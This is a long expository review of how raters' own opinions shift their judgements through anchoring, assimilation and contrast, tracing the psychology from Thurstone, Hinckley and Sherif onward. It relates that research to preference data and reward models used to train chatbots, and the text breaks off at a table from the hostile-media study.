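# Anchoring and assimilation effects in human preference judgements used for training

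## What raters are asked to do and what training assumes about their answers

Anchoring and assimilation effects are shifts in judgement caused by a person's reference point. Someone who has just put down a heavy suitcase finds the next one light. Someone with firm views on taxation may hear a moderate speech on the subject as more hostile or more friendly to those views than it is. Psychologists have studied such shifts in opinion since the 1930s.

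These shifts matter for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots partly on the judgements of raters (annotators or labellers in much of the literature), who decide which of several answers is better. If a rater's own opinion changes what position an answer seems to take, or how good it seems, the recorded judgement partly reflects that opinion, and a system trained on the judgement learns from the opinion too.

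### How people make preference data

A rater sees a prompt, which may be one question or a whole conversation, and two or more answers that a language model has written to it. The rater records a judgement, and a collection of such judgements is called preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and told them that lying does not count as helpful. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had each labeller rank between four and nine answers, since a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

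Raters may choose between two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise judgement) or score a single answer, say from 1 to 7 (a graded judgement). According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, developers mostly train on comparisons and keep scores as side information. Many interfaces combine the two formats by having raters also mark how much better the winner is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers then often discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer won.

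Some preference datasets exclude disagreements between raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al., 2025) collected three to five judgements of each pair on a six-step scale and kept the three that agreed most. This is sensible if an excluded rater was careless, but less so if that rater was judging a political answer from the opposing side.

Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the training text. AI systems now supply some of the judgements too, and Lambert describes the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models as unknown. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. Human judgement is most useful where no answer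 key exists, as with contested political and moral questions.

### From a choice to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the pattern that later work on chatbots followed. The raters were contractors who watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices while training an agent to maximise the predicted reward. When raters compare written answers instead of clips, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

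The function fitted to the choices is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much raters would like that answer. Nobody supplies the right number. It has to come out of the choices, and the bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). Then

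P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the two scores are equal, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, d is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of three points gives about 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from the raters' choices. For each recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to that choice. When d is 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The program adjusts the model to make the total penalty over all the data as small as it can. If 73 out of 100 raters picked A, and no other data affects the two scores, they end up about one point apart.

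The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because a policy can find odd texts that score well for bad reasons, developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the model they started with:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty at every token, the word-sized unit in which a language model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still lacks any account of whose preferences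 count.

### One scale of quality, with noise around it

The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so it cannot distinguish noise from consistent disagreement between raters. The 73 raters who picked A and the 27 who picked B may all have found the answers close, and each would have picked A about three times in four. In that case, the split is noise. Or 73 of them might pick A every time and 27 might pick B every time, because the answers take different sides on an issue and the raters do too. The fitted difference is about one point in both cases.

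*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally states the assumption that a single reward function determines every choice probability. The paper lists differences between annotators among the ways real data break this assumption, and cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mixture of annotator types behind them. Raj (2026) observes in *PEBS* that standard training pools everyone's choices and drops the record of who made each one. He adds that on a 0–100 scale some raters bunch their scores together, some spread them out, and some start from a different baseline.

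Developers have always known that raters make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Unlike random answers, errors that come from a rater's politics have a direction and recur on the same kind of question. The formula can account for such errors by using d + b in place of d, where b depends on who is judging and what the answers are about. This b is a rater effect, meaning any part of a judgement that comes from the rater and not from the item. If the b's in a pool of raters scatter evenly around zero, they roughly cancel out, but if the pool leans one way, adding more raters from the same pool will not remove the lean.

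Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, divide the usual assumption about ratings into three parts: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal. They grant that this is a fair approximation when one answer is plainly better than the other, as it often is. They worry about judgements of harm, neutrality or appropriateness, where people may form a preference on the spot or understand the criterion differently. It seems right to limit the criticism to such judgements, since neither problem is needed to explain why raters prefer a program that runs to one that crashes.

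### Thurstone's judges

The assumption is almost a century old. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, asked how to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. An item, he supposed, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter in a bell curve around a most common one, and that most common impression is the item's scale value, S. When two items come close together on the scale, their curves overlap and people sometimes reverse the order. The rate of reversals therefore gives the distance:

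S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the share of judgements favouring item 1, the σ's are the spreads of the two sets of impressions, and r is the correlation between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance is 1.41 times x₁₂. A 73% majority then means the items are about 0.87 spreads apart. The Bradley–Terry model belongs to the same family. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that these models differ in the shape of noise they assume, and that Bradley–Terry uses the shape that yields the 1/(1 + e^(−d)) curve.

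Thurstone derived his law for one observer judging the same pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each person judges once, he had to assume that judgements vary between people in the same way that one person's judgements vary over repeated trials. He thought this assumption was safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way" because some members were biased towards certain features of the item and others against them. A group is unlikely to split this way over handwriting, but normally does over political answers.

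A year later, Thurstone applied the method to politics anyway. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, he had two or three hundred people sort 80 to 100 statements, on pacifism for instance, into eleven piles from one extreme to the other. A statement's scale value was the median of its placements. He used the sorters only as measuring instruments, writing, "We do not ask them for their own opinions." He recognized that their opinions might still affect the scale, and compared this risk to a yardstick that gave different lengths for a rug and a picture. Until someone produced evidence otherwise, he would assume that a militarist and a pacifist find it equally hard to say which of two statements is more militaristic. He proposed testing this by building the scale twice, once with sorters from each camp, and comparing the results. E. D. Hinckley published a study of this question in 1932.

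Thurstone's sorters only had to judge where a statement fell on a scale of opinion, which a fair-minded pacifist can do even for a militarist slogan. People who rate AI answers usually have to judge which answer is better, and it is much harder to keep their own views on the issue out of that judgement.

### The rater's own position as an anchor

Psychologists who studied the problem after the Second World War started with the person making the judgement. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed what became social judgment theory, which Sherif summarizes in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, a paper based on a 1958 address. In this theory, a person who cares about an issue already has a scale for judging positions on it. The person's own position is usually the main anchor on that scale, the point from which they judge how near or far other positions are. He cites an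 experiment by Carolyn Sherif in which people sorted 100 numbered cards into groups. They grouped bare numbers by tens and other convenient units. When the numbers had a dollar sign in front and people were told to read them as clothing prices, the groups followed the sorters' income and social standing.

Sherif thought a single point on a scale describes an attitude poorly, because two people at the same point may tolerate very different amounts of disagreement. He divided the scale into three ranges. The latitude of acceptance contains the position a person likes best and any others they can accept. The latitude of rejection contains the positions they find objectionable, and the latitude of noncommitment contains those they mark as neither. Before the 1956 American presidential election, Sherif and his collaborators gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from strongly Republican to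 strongly Democratic, and had them mark the acceptable and objectionable ones. Most students near either end rejected more positions than they accepted. Students in the middle showed no such pronounced pattern.

Sherif attributed the narrowness of committed people to ego-involvement, the degree to which a person's stand on an issue is part of their identity. He gave the example of a Baptist, who says "I am a Baptist" rather than reporting a positive opinion of a particular church. A person can hold an extreme view without caring much about it, but the election study cannot fully separate ego-involvement from extremity because the researchers recruited campaign workers from both parties.

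The anchor and latitudes produce two effects, assimilation and contrast. Assimilation is the tendency to judge a message in or near the latitude of acceptance as closer to one's own position than it is. Contrast is the tendency to judge a message well outside that latitude as farther away than it is.

### One answer, two raters

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a country should reduce gun deaths, and the answer reviews some research and recommends licences for owners and a register of handguns. On a scale from 1 (no restrictions) to 7 (a near-total ban), suppose a large mixed panel would place the answer at 6 (all numbers here are invented). One rater favours gun control, and her own view is at 5. The answer is within the range she accepts, so she assimilates it, placing it at 5.5 and seeing a sensible proposal close to her own view. Another rater's view is at 1, and he feels strongly about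 it. He contrasts the answer with his view, placing it at 7 and seeing a call for confiscation. The two effects don't always shift ratings in opposite directions. If the first rater's own view were at 7, assimilation would raise her rating of the answer, just as contrast raised his.

Raters can also differ on how good the answer seems, apart from where it seems to stand. The supporter might give it 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and the opponent 3, because she finds the same studies solid and he finds them cherry-picked. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, a confusing name because it refers to the perceived strength of evidence, not distance on a scale. Either shift can occur alone. The opponent could correctly place the answer's position at 6 and still find the argument weak, or misplace it at 7 and still admit that the answer was clear and well sourced. One shift can also cause the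 other. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down one-sided answers, a rater who wrongly sees a balanced answer as extreme will mark it down while following the guidelines exactly.

The task itself can also shift a rater's judgement. A rater who opposes gun control may find a licensing proposal mild when it appears beside an answer that demands the seizure of all private guns. His views have not changed, but the other answer now serves as an anchor. A rater with no opinion about guns could show the same effect. Thurstone noticed something similar with handwriting, where an unusually fine specimen tends to make the one beside it look less excellent, though he thought the effect was slight for such complex material.

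All of this appears in the preference data as a click on one answer or the other. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know the rater's own position, ask the rater to judge an answer's position separately from its quality, and vary what else the rater sees.

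## How a judge's own position shifts graded judgements

### Hinckley's eleven piles

Thurstone's method worked only if the sorters' own opinions did not affect where they put the statements. He and his colleague E. J. Chave made this a formal condition in *The Measurement of Attitude*. They wrote that the scale "must transcend the group measured" and that the method had to be tested for this experimentally before it could be accepted.

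In *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932), Hinckley tested whether judges' own opinions affect how they grade statements. He chose the social position of Black Americans because he could find opposed groups of judges on the issue at the universities of Florida and Chicago. He spent a year collecting statements and pruning them to 114, ranging from the view that Black people were no better than animals to a demand for full social equality. He then recruited 850 students, 600 of them white and 250 Black. Each student first ticked whichever of six other statements came closest to their own view, then sorted the 114 statements into eleven piles according to how high a social position each statement gave Black people. Hinckley used the ticks to divide the white students into a hostile group and a friendly group, and left out the neutral ones.

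Hinckley calculated each statement's scale value (its median placement) separately for each group. The values from hostile and friendly whites correlated at .980, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and those from hostile whites and Black students correlated at .935. The two white groups put the 32 statements he chose for the finished scale in the same order, with one exception. He concluded that a judge's own position does not affect a carefully built scale.

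But a correlation is a poor test of this. If the hostile whites had placed every statement exactly two piles higher than the friendly ones did, the correlation would still have been 1. Hinckley did check for a shift and found a small one: hostile whites placed statements an average of 0.27 of a pile higher, or more favourable to Black people, than friendly whites did. This is a contrast effect, because each group placed the statements farther from its own end of the scale. For the 32 statements in the finished scale, the shift was 0.17, about one and a half times the probable error of a single scale value, and Hinckley thought it could easily be chance. But an average over 32 statements normally has a smaller error than a single scale value. It is hard to tell how much smaller here, because the same judges sorted all the statements and their errors may have run in the same direction.

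The comparison with Black judges leaves more room for an effect, because a correlation of .935 means that the two sets of values share 87% of their variance, compared with 96% for a correlation of .980. Hinckley reports no average shift for this comparison, although one would expect the largest shift there.

### The judges Hinckley discarded

Hinckley discarded the results of any student who put 30 or more of the 114 statements in one pile. An even spread would put about ten in each, and he reasoned that anyone who put more than a quarter in a single pile had sorted carelessly. He noticed that some white students had bunched their cards at the extremes, and that this was "especially noticeable" among the Black students.

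Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif objected in 1952 that Hinckley's rule removed the very judges whose attitudes mattered. In their view, bunching statements into one pile reflected a strong attitude. For example, a lukewarm judge might put the (invented) statement "Black children deserve good schools of their own" in the middle. Someone who regards anything short of equality as an insult might put it at the bottom, next to the openly racist statements. If this second judge treats a couple of dozen lukewarm statements the same way, the bottom pile passes 30 and Hinckley discards everything that judge sorted.

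According to Sherif's later summary, he and Hovland tested the idea by giving Hinckley's statements to 300 students, about a third of them Black. Each student sorted the statements twice, about two weeks apart, once into Hinckley's eleven piles and once into any number of piles they chose. The order varied between students. Hovland and Sherif predicted that students with strong attitudes would concentrate their cards at the extremes, with more at the end opposite their own view, and that moderate students would spread their cards more evenly. They also predicted that statements with a sharp position would stay in place, while neutral statements would move. Sherif reports that the results supported these predictions, and that the neutral statements moved mostly towards the end the student opposed.

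The second sorting was a check on carelessness. The students who had heaped their cards in the eleven-pile version used only three or four piles when they could choose the number, although nobody knew at the first session that there would be another. This is good evidence that the heaping was stable, but weaker evidence against carelessness, because a student who wants to finish early might use very few piles on both days. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for the direction of the heaps, since a hurried student has no reason to pile the cards at the end opposite his own opinion.

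Neither Hinckley's paper nor Sherif's summary reports how many judges the 30-card rule excluded. Without that number, the objection shows that the rule could have hidden an effect, but not how much of an effect it hid.

Hinckley also lost about half the class at one of the Black colleges, who resented the study and refused to take part. The other half sorted much like everyone else, and he took this as a sign that emotion does not influence the sorting. But the students who refused were presumably the angriest. A developer who drops raters for using only the ends of the scale can make the same mistake with preference data.

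### Lifting weights

It is hard to say how far a judge has misplaced a political statement, because we know its true position only from other judges. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), therefore looked for assimilation and contrast in judgements of weights, which are simpler and have a known value in grams.

Six male students pulled a cord that lifted a hidden weight, and rated its heaviness from 1 to 6. The six weights were 55, 75, 93, 109, 125 and 141 grams, and in the first session the students used the six ratings about equally often. In each of the next nine sessions, the student first lifted an anchor, which he was told to call 6, and then rated a second weight. The anchor stayed the same throughout a session. The lightest anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, and the heaviest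 anchor weighed 347 grams. Each student made 300 judgements per session, or 3,000 in all.

The 141-gram anchor drew ratings up towards it (assimilation). Anchors well above the series pushed ratings down and compressed them into the lower part of the scale (contrast). The pattern was much the same for all six students. Two smaller experiments, one with four students and one with three, used light anchors at or below the bottom of the series. Anchors at the bottom or just below it drew ratings down, and more distant ones pushed them up. In the three-student experiment, the researchers describe the assimilation only as "quite likely".

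The instruction to call the anchor 6 complicates these results. Imagine a student who takes 55 grams as 1 and 347 grams as 6, and spaces the other ratings evenly between them. He should rate a 141-gram weight at

1 + 5 × (141 − 55) / (347 − 55) ≈ 2.5

A judge may rate a weight 6 in the first session and lower in a later one, after the experimenter has introduced heavier weights. The weight need not feel any lighter to him, because the scale now has to cover a wider range. This kind of contrast may be a change in what the numbers mean.

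An extended scale cannot explain the assimilation, because the 141-gram weight was already a 6. The students may instead have confused similar weights. A student who lifted a weight he knew to be a 6, then one of 125 grams that felt almost the same, might have called that a 6 too. The students were capable of such mistakes, since they only had to place the weights correctly half the time to qualify for the anchor sessions.

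Sherif and colleagues wanted to understand persuasion. In their example, someone who expects peaceful atomic power in five years hears that experts say at least ten, and may move to six or seven. In other cases, a distant claim only makes people hold their view more firmly. The weight judgements show that a single task can produce both effects, and that distance from the anchor can decide which one appears. They don't show at what distance one effect gives way to the other for opinions. Even for weights, the researchers expected that distance to depend on the range of the series.

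Opinions also differ from weights because a person's own position has no number attached, often lies among the statements instead of beyond them, and matters to the person. *The effects of judges' attitudes on ratings of attitude statements* (1971), a theoretical analysis, argues that models built on laboratory stimuli fail here because those stimuli usually differ only in the quality being judged. Attitude statements differ in other ways at the same time, perhaps in tone or in the values they appeal to. Sherif recalls that the psychologist F. L. Wells noted in 1908 that people rank weights by how heavy they are but rank pieces of music by their own taste. Sorting political statements seems to fall between the two.

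### Fewer piles and more rejection

Another weakness of Hovland and Sherif's study was that they had not recruited a group of hostile white judges in advance. The students who used few piles were mostly Black, and a critic could say they did so because segregated schools had given them a worse education. LaFave and Sherif, in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* (1968), tried to close this gap with 317 students from three groups. They considered 95 students at a Black state university, in a southern city with fully segregated schools, the most involved in the issue, followed by 78 members of a white fraternity known for its attachment to southern traditions, and then 144 white students from ordinary classes.

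Each student sorted 25 descriptions of people into any number of piles, ordered from most integrationist to most segregationist. One described someone who wants integration "to proceed at a reasonable pace", and another described someone who would stop Black people from voting. The students then marked each pile as acceptable or objectionable, or left it unmarked.

Five or more piles were used by 7% of the Black students, 23% of the fraternity members and 36% of the other white students. More than 87% of the Black students and 59% of the fraternity members rejected more descriptions than they accepted. The other white students more often accepted at least as many as they rejected. They were also more likely to leave a pile unmarked (about 42%, compared with about 30% in the other two groups), although this difference was statistically weaker.

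The fraternity results count against the explanation from schooling, since these white students also used fewer piles than their white classmates. It is harder to separate involvement from the other differences between the groups, because the Black students had the most at stake, the most direct knowledge of segregation and the most uniform opinions. LaFave and Sherif do report one telling case from their pilot work, though it involves only one Black student. They had heard that his peers considered him too deferential to whites, and they predicted before he sorted the cards that he would use many piles. He used eight, while no other Black student used more than six.

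The fourth finding concerns the descriptions in the middle. To compare students who used different numbers of piles, LaFave and Sherif converted every placement to a common scale:

v = 100p / (k + 1)

Here p is the number of the pile, counting from the integrationist end, and k is how many piles the student used. The second of five piles becomes 200/6, or about 33. With one exception, placements varied more for descriptions near the middle of this scale than for those near the ends. LaFave and Sherif took this to confirm that the placements of ambiguous items shift most.

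The scatter is real, but some of it follows from the formula. A student with two piles can only give a description 33 or 67, so one that belongs at 50 lands 17 points away. A clearly integrationist description goes into the first pile however many piles there are, and gets 33 from a student with two piles, 25 from one with three and 17 from one with five. The middle descriptions would therefore scatter more even if the students differed only in how many piles they liked to use. The scatter also doesn't show whether the integrationists pushed the middle descriptions one way and the segregationists the other. The evidence for that is still the earlier study with Hinckley's statements.

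### A formula for the shift

Sherif and Hovland brought their argument together in a 1961 book, *Social Judgment*. A simple formula captures the main idea. It is only an illustration, and nobody fitted it to the data above:

judged position = T + a × (P − T)

T is the text's true position, or at least the position a large mixed panel would give it. P is the rater's own position, and a is the fraction of the distance from T to P that the judgement moves. This fraction is positive when the text falls in the rater's latitude of acceptance (assimilation), negative in the latitude of rejection (contrast) and about zero in the latitude of noncommitment.

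Suppose the chatbot's answer on gun deaths has a true position of 6. If a is 0.5 for the supporter of gun control, whose own view is at 5, she places the answer at 6 + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 5.5. If a is −0.2 for the opponent, whose own view is at 1, he places it at 6 − 0.2 × (1 − 6) = 7. Their placements of the same answer differ by 1.5 points.

Contrast can also make a balanced answer look slanted to raters on both sides. Suppose the answer's true position is 4, and two committed raters at 1 and 7 both reject it, with the same a of −0.2. The rater at 1 places it at 4.6 and the rater at 7 places it at 3.4, so each thinks it leans towards the other's side.

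Taken literally, the formula implies that two nearly identical answers could move in opposite directions, because a changes sign at the edge of a latitude. Real judgements probably change more gradually. With a fixed a, contrast also grows with distance, so the opponent of gun control would place an answer that belongs at 7 at 8.2, which is off the scale. He has to record a 7, so the end of the scale hides some of the shift in extreme texts. For texts in the middle to shift most, as Sherif says they do, a would also have to be larger when a text's position is unclear. This seems plausible, since a vague statement gives the judge more freedom to decide what it means.

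### Other explanations

By the 1960s, researchers mostly argued about why judges with different opinions sort statements differently. One explanation was Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge each new thing against a running average of what they have met before. On this theory, a person who mostly hears integrationist opinions would come to treat them as normal, so a middling statement would sound segregationist.

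This theory fits the shift that Hinckley dismissed. A change in what counts as normal should move all the statements by a similar amount, and Hinckley saw no sign that the shift depended on a statement's position on the scale. But lifting a 141-gram anchor before every weight raises the running average, which should make the other weights seem lighter, and the students rated them heavier. The theory also doesn't explain why committed judges would put so many cards at both ends of the scale.

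Harry Upshaw proposed in 1962 that a judge's own position affects his ratings by changing the range of the scale. In this account, known as variable perspective, a judge fits the rating scale to the whole span of opinion he has in mind, which always includes his own. He therefore stretches the scale only when his opinion lies outside the range of the statements he is rating.

Suppose that the statements run from 0 to 10 on an underlying dimension, and that a judge stands at 12. A judge inside the range who sorts the statements into eleven piles puts one at 0 in pile 1, one at 5 in pile 6 and one at 10 in pile 11. The judge at 12 has to spread the same eleven piles over a span from 0 to 12, so the statement at 0 stays in pile 1, but the one at 5 drops to about 5.2 and the one at 10 to about 9.3. The statements that move all shift away from his own end, which looks like contrast, and those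 closest to his own view move most.

Upshaw's account explains the effect of heavy anchors well, because the 347-gram weight makes the students stretch their scale in this way. It also fits Hinckley's result. If the judges he kept stood within the range of his statements, they should have agreed closely, and they did. But it does not fit Sherif's report that neutral statements moved while sharply worded ones stayed in place. A stretched scale should shift the statements at the judge's own end most, and it shouldn't make statements cluster at both ends.

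Upshaw suspected that Hovland and Sherif got their results because some of their judges held views outside the range of Hinckley's statements. LaFave and Sherif replied that their own descriptions included people so extreme, in both directions, that hardly any student could have been more extreme, and judges' placements of the middle descriptions still varied most. This only partly answers Upshaw, because they measured how much placements varied, while his account is about the direction in which they shift.

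Henri Tajfel found that people exaggerate the differences between things once they have put them into separate classes. J. Richard Eiser built on this finding in a 1971 experiment, in which people rated statements about the non-medical use of drugs from "extremely permissive" to "extremely restrictive". Some learned that the permissive statements came from one newspaper and the restrictive ones from another, and they rated the two sets as farther apart than a control group did. A judge's own opinion could have the same effect, by dividing the statements into those he agrees with and those he doesn't.

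In Eiser's accentuation account, the labels on the scale also matter. A judge readily places his own side and his opponents at opposite extremes when the approving label is at his own end, but avoids the extremes when the disapproving label is there. In their book *Attitudes and Decisions*, Eiser and Joop van der Pligt describe an experiment that reversed the labels. People who agreed with the pro statements gave more polarized ratings than their opponents when the approving label was at the "pro" end, and their opponents gave the more polarized ratings when it was at the other end.

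Corenblum and Corfield (1976), in *The effect of attitude and statement favorability upon the judgment of attitude*, compared these theories directly. Psychology students with extreme attitudes for or against legal abortion rated statements in sets of three. Each set had two pro or two con statements, followed by a moderate one. Students who favoured legal abortion rated the pro and moderate statements as favourable and the con statements as unfavourable. Students who opposed it gave less extreme ratings.

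Social judgment theory and adaptation-level theory both implied that these students would shift their ratings of statements away from their own side, but the supporters of legal abortion shifted their ratings of the moderate statement towards theirs. Corenblum and Corfield concluded that accentuation explained the results better. Eiser's account would predict the asymmetry between the two camps, because "favourable" is a pleasant word and it described only one side. However, some students may have rated how favourably they felt about a statement rather than how favourable it was to abortion.

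Accentuation can also explain the envelopes that Hinckley discarded. His top pile was for statements that gave Black people the "highest social position", an approving label for the end favorable to Black people. Judges on that side should have polarized most, and Hinckley saw the most bunching among the Black students. LaFave and Sherif's students sorted statements from "very integrationist" to "very segregationist". A member of a traditional southern fraternity in those years could accept the second label without embarrassment, so Eiser's account can explain why the fraternity members polarized too. Ego-involvement predicts the same result, and the study's design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

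### Whether judges see differently or only answer differently

These explanations leave it unclear whether an opponent of gun control who rates an answer 7 finds it more extreme than other people do or only means something different by 7.

A judge who only stretches or shifts the scale can't reverse the order of two statements. Hinckley's hostile and friendly whites agreed on the order of 31 of his 32 statements, which suggests that the judges he kept saw much the same differences between the statements. But a judge could see every statement as more hostile than it is and still order them correctly, so this agreement doesn't show that the judges understood the statements the same way. Eiser's reversed labels are better evidence, because if the ratings change when only the words at the ends of the scale change, at least that part of the effect comes from how judges answer and not from how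 they understand the statements.

Sherif reports that people in his studies often complained about the scale. Some said it did not go far enough, and others that it went too far for them to rate properly. He took the complaints to mean that these people already had their own scale, which did not match his. Upshaw's account explains the complaints just as easily. Sherif also doubted that anyone could fully separate judging from evaluating, and called the two "inextricably intermingled".

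The heaps are the hardest case. A judge who puts thirty statements in the bottom pile may be unable to see much difference between them, or may see the differences and think they don't matter. The instructions asked for sorting, and a person can sort apples into "rotten" and "fine" while knowing that some are more rotten than others. Asking the same judge which of two statements is more hostile would help tell these two possibilities apart, since a pairwise judgement doesn't use a scale.

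Hinckley mentioned one more possibility, which he left for later study. In a town where Black and white people never eat together, a statement in favour of sharing a table may seem to give Black people the highest possible recognition. Where they eat together every day, it seems to give them much less. Two judges with the same attitude could therefore understand the statement differently because of where they live, and place it differently without either being biased.

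A rater's own position can shift or stretch their scores for AI answers, or lead them to give moderate and extreme answers the same score. Both effects do the same damage when a developer averages the scores, because a 7 from one rater counts the same as a 7 from another. A statistician with enough of a rater's scores can correct a shift or stretch, but no calculation on identical scores can recover which answers were moderate and which were extreme.

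There is reasonably good evidence that committed people's graded judgements shift away from their own position. Hinckley found a slight shift even after discarding the judges most likely to show it, and Sherif reports a larger one in the neutral statements. Much of the shift may come from how people use the scale.

There is much less evidence for assimilation. The clearest demonstration comes from thirteen students lifting weights, and only a narrow range of anchors produced the effect. In the sorting studies, strongly committed judges already place statements that favour their side at or near the end of the scale, so those statements have little room to move closer. The supporters of legal abortion did shift their ratings of a moderate statement towards their own side. But Eiser's theory, which predicted this, does not need to assume that people see nearby opinions as nearer than they are.

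## How perceived agreement changes what a text seems to say and how good it seems

The sorting studies used single sentences on cards, but people who rate AI answers read several paragraphs at a time, often with arguments from both sides, and come away with a sense of whether the writer shares their view. Perceived agreement is how closely a reader thinks the view of a text or its source matches their own, whether or not they are right.

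### A speech about alcohol in a dry state

According to Jackman and Sherif's *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, Oklahoma was the only American state in the 1950s that completely banned making and selling spirits. Five attempts to repeal the ban had failed since 1907, as had a 1957 attempt to restrict weak beer. The issue came to a head every few years, and people on both sides cared about it.

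Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif used the dispute to test social judgment theory on a whole message and published the results in 1957. For the "dry" side they recruited 183 people from temperance groups, the Salvation Army and strict religious colleges. Committed "wets" had no such organisations, so the researchers used 25 people they or their assistants knew personally. They added 290 students from ordinary college classes.

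Each participant marked which of nine statements came closest to their own view. The statements ranged from A, that alcohol is the curse of mankind and should be completely banned, to I, that there should be no restrictions on it. In one of the speeches, the speaker argued for position F, a moderately anti-prohibition view that people should be allowed to buy limited quantities for special occasions. Listeners marked where they thought the speaker stood and rated the speech on scales such as fair to unfair.

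Drys placed the speech closer to the wet end than its actual position, F, and wets placed it closer to the dry end. People whose own view was close to F placed the speech about right and were the most likely to call it fair. The share who called it fair fell as listeners' own views got farther from F in either direction. Both groups' placements show contrast, as the displacement formula predicts when committed people on opposite sides reject a moderate text.

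The experiment is less informative about assimilation. When a listener at F places the speech at F, the two positions already match, so assimilation could only appear in people a step or two away. The groups also differed in much more than their views on alcohol, and the sample of wets was only 25 acquaintances of the research team. Because the same people rated position and fairness, we can't tell from the results whether listeners thought the speech unfair because it seemed extreme, or already disliked it and so judged it extreme.

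### Liked candidates seem closer

Assimilation is easier to find in how voters see politicians. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent (1974) used a national survey from the 1968 presidential election, in which people placed themselves and the candidates on a seven-point scale from immediate withdrawal from Vietnam to complete military victory. Hubert Humphrey's dovish supporters tended to see him as a dove, while his hawkish supporters saw him as more of a hawk. Richard Nixon's supporters did the same with him. Both men had been vague about the war, so voters could read their own views into the candidates' positions. Voters also tended to exaggerate their distance from candidates they disliked, but this contrast effect was weaker.

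Voters choose candidates they believe agree with them, and this alone can make supporters place a candidate closer to themselves than other voters do, even if liking him has no effect on where they place him. Suppose a candidate says so little that voters guess his position at random, with equal numbers placing him at 2, 4 and 6 regardless of their own positions. Each voter then supports him only if the guess matches the voter's own position. His supporters' placements therefore match their own positions exactly, which looks like assimilation. Among the other voters, those at 2 place him at 4 or 6 and those at 6 place him at 2 or 4, which looks like contrast, although no voter's own views affected the guess.

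Persuasion is a third possibility, since a voter who likes a candidate may adopt his position. In 1983, Charles Judd, David Kenny and Jon Krosnick used statistical models meant to separate the effect of liking on perceived position from the other reasons the two are correlated. Such models depend on assumptions about what causes what, which a single survey can't check. An experiment could check them by randomly attributing the same words to a source people like or to one they dislike.

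The same problem affects ratings of AI answers. If a rater calls an answer both balanced and excellent, the rater may have rated it highly because it seemed balanced, or may have found it balanced because they already liked it.

### The same news, hostile to both sides

Partisans mostly complain about the news, even though they might be expected to find support in it if people see what they like as agreeing with them. In 1980, *Time* magazine printed two letters about the same article on Ronald Reagan. One reader called it a hatchet job, and the other asked why the magazine didn't just endorse him.

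Vallone, Ross and Lepper telephoned 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 election for *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). Of these voters, 66% thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89% said it went against their own candidate. But the voters had all followed different coverage, so some of them may have been right. After the election, the researchers had supporters of each candidate rate specific articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and most regarded the election as a dead issue.

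For their main study, they chose an issue that people felt more strongly about. In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, after Israeli forces had moved into the western part of the city. Within six weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. All the students watched the same 36 minutes of network television news and then filled in a questionnaire.

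| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
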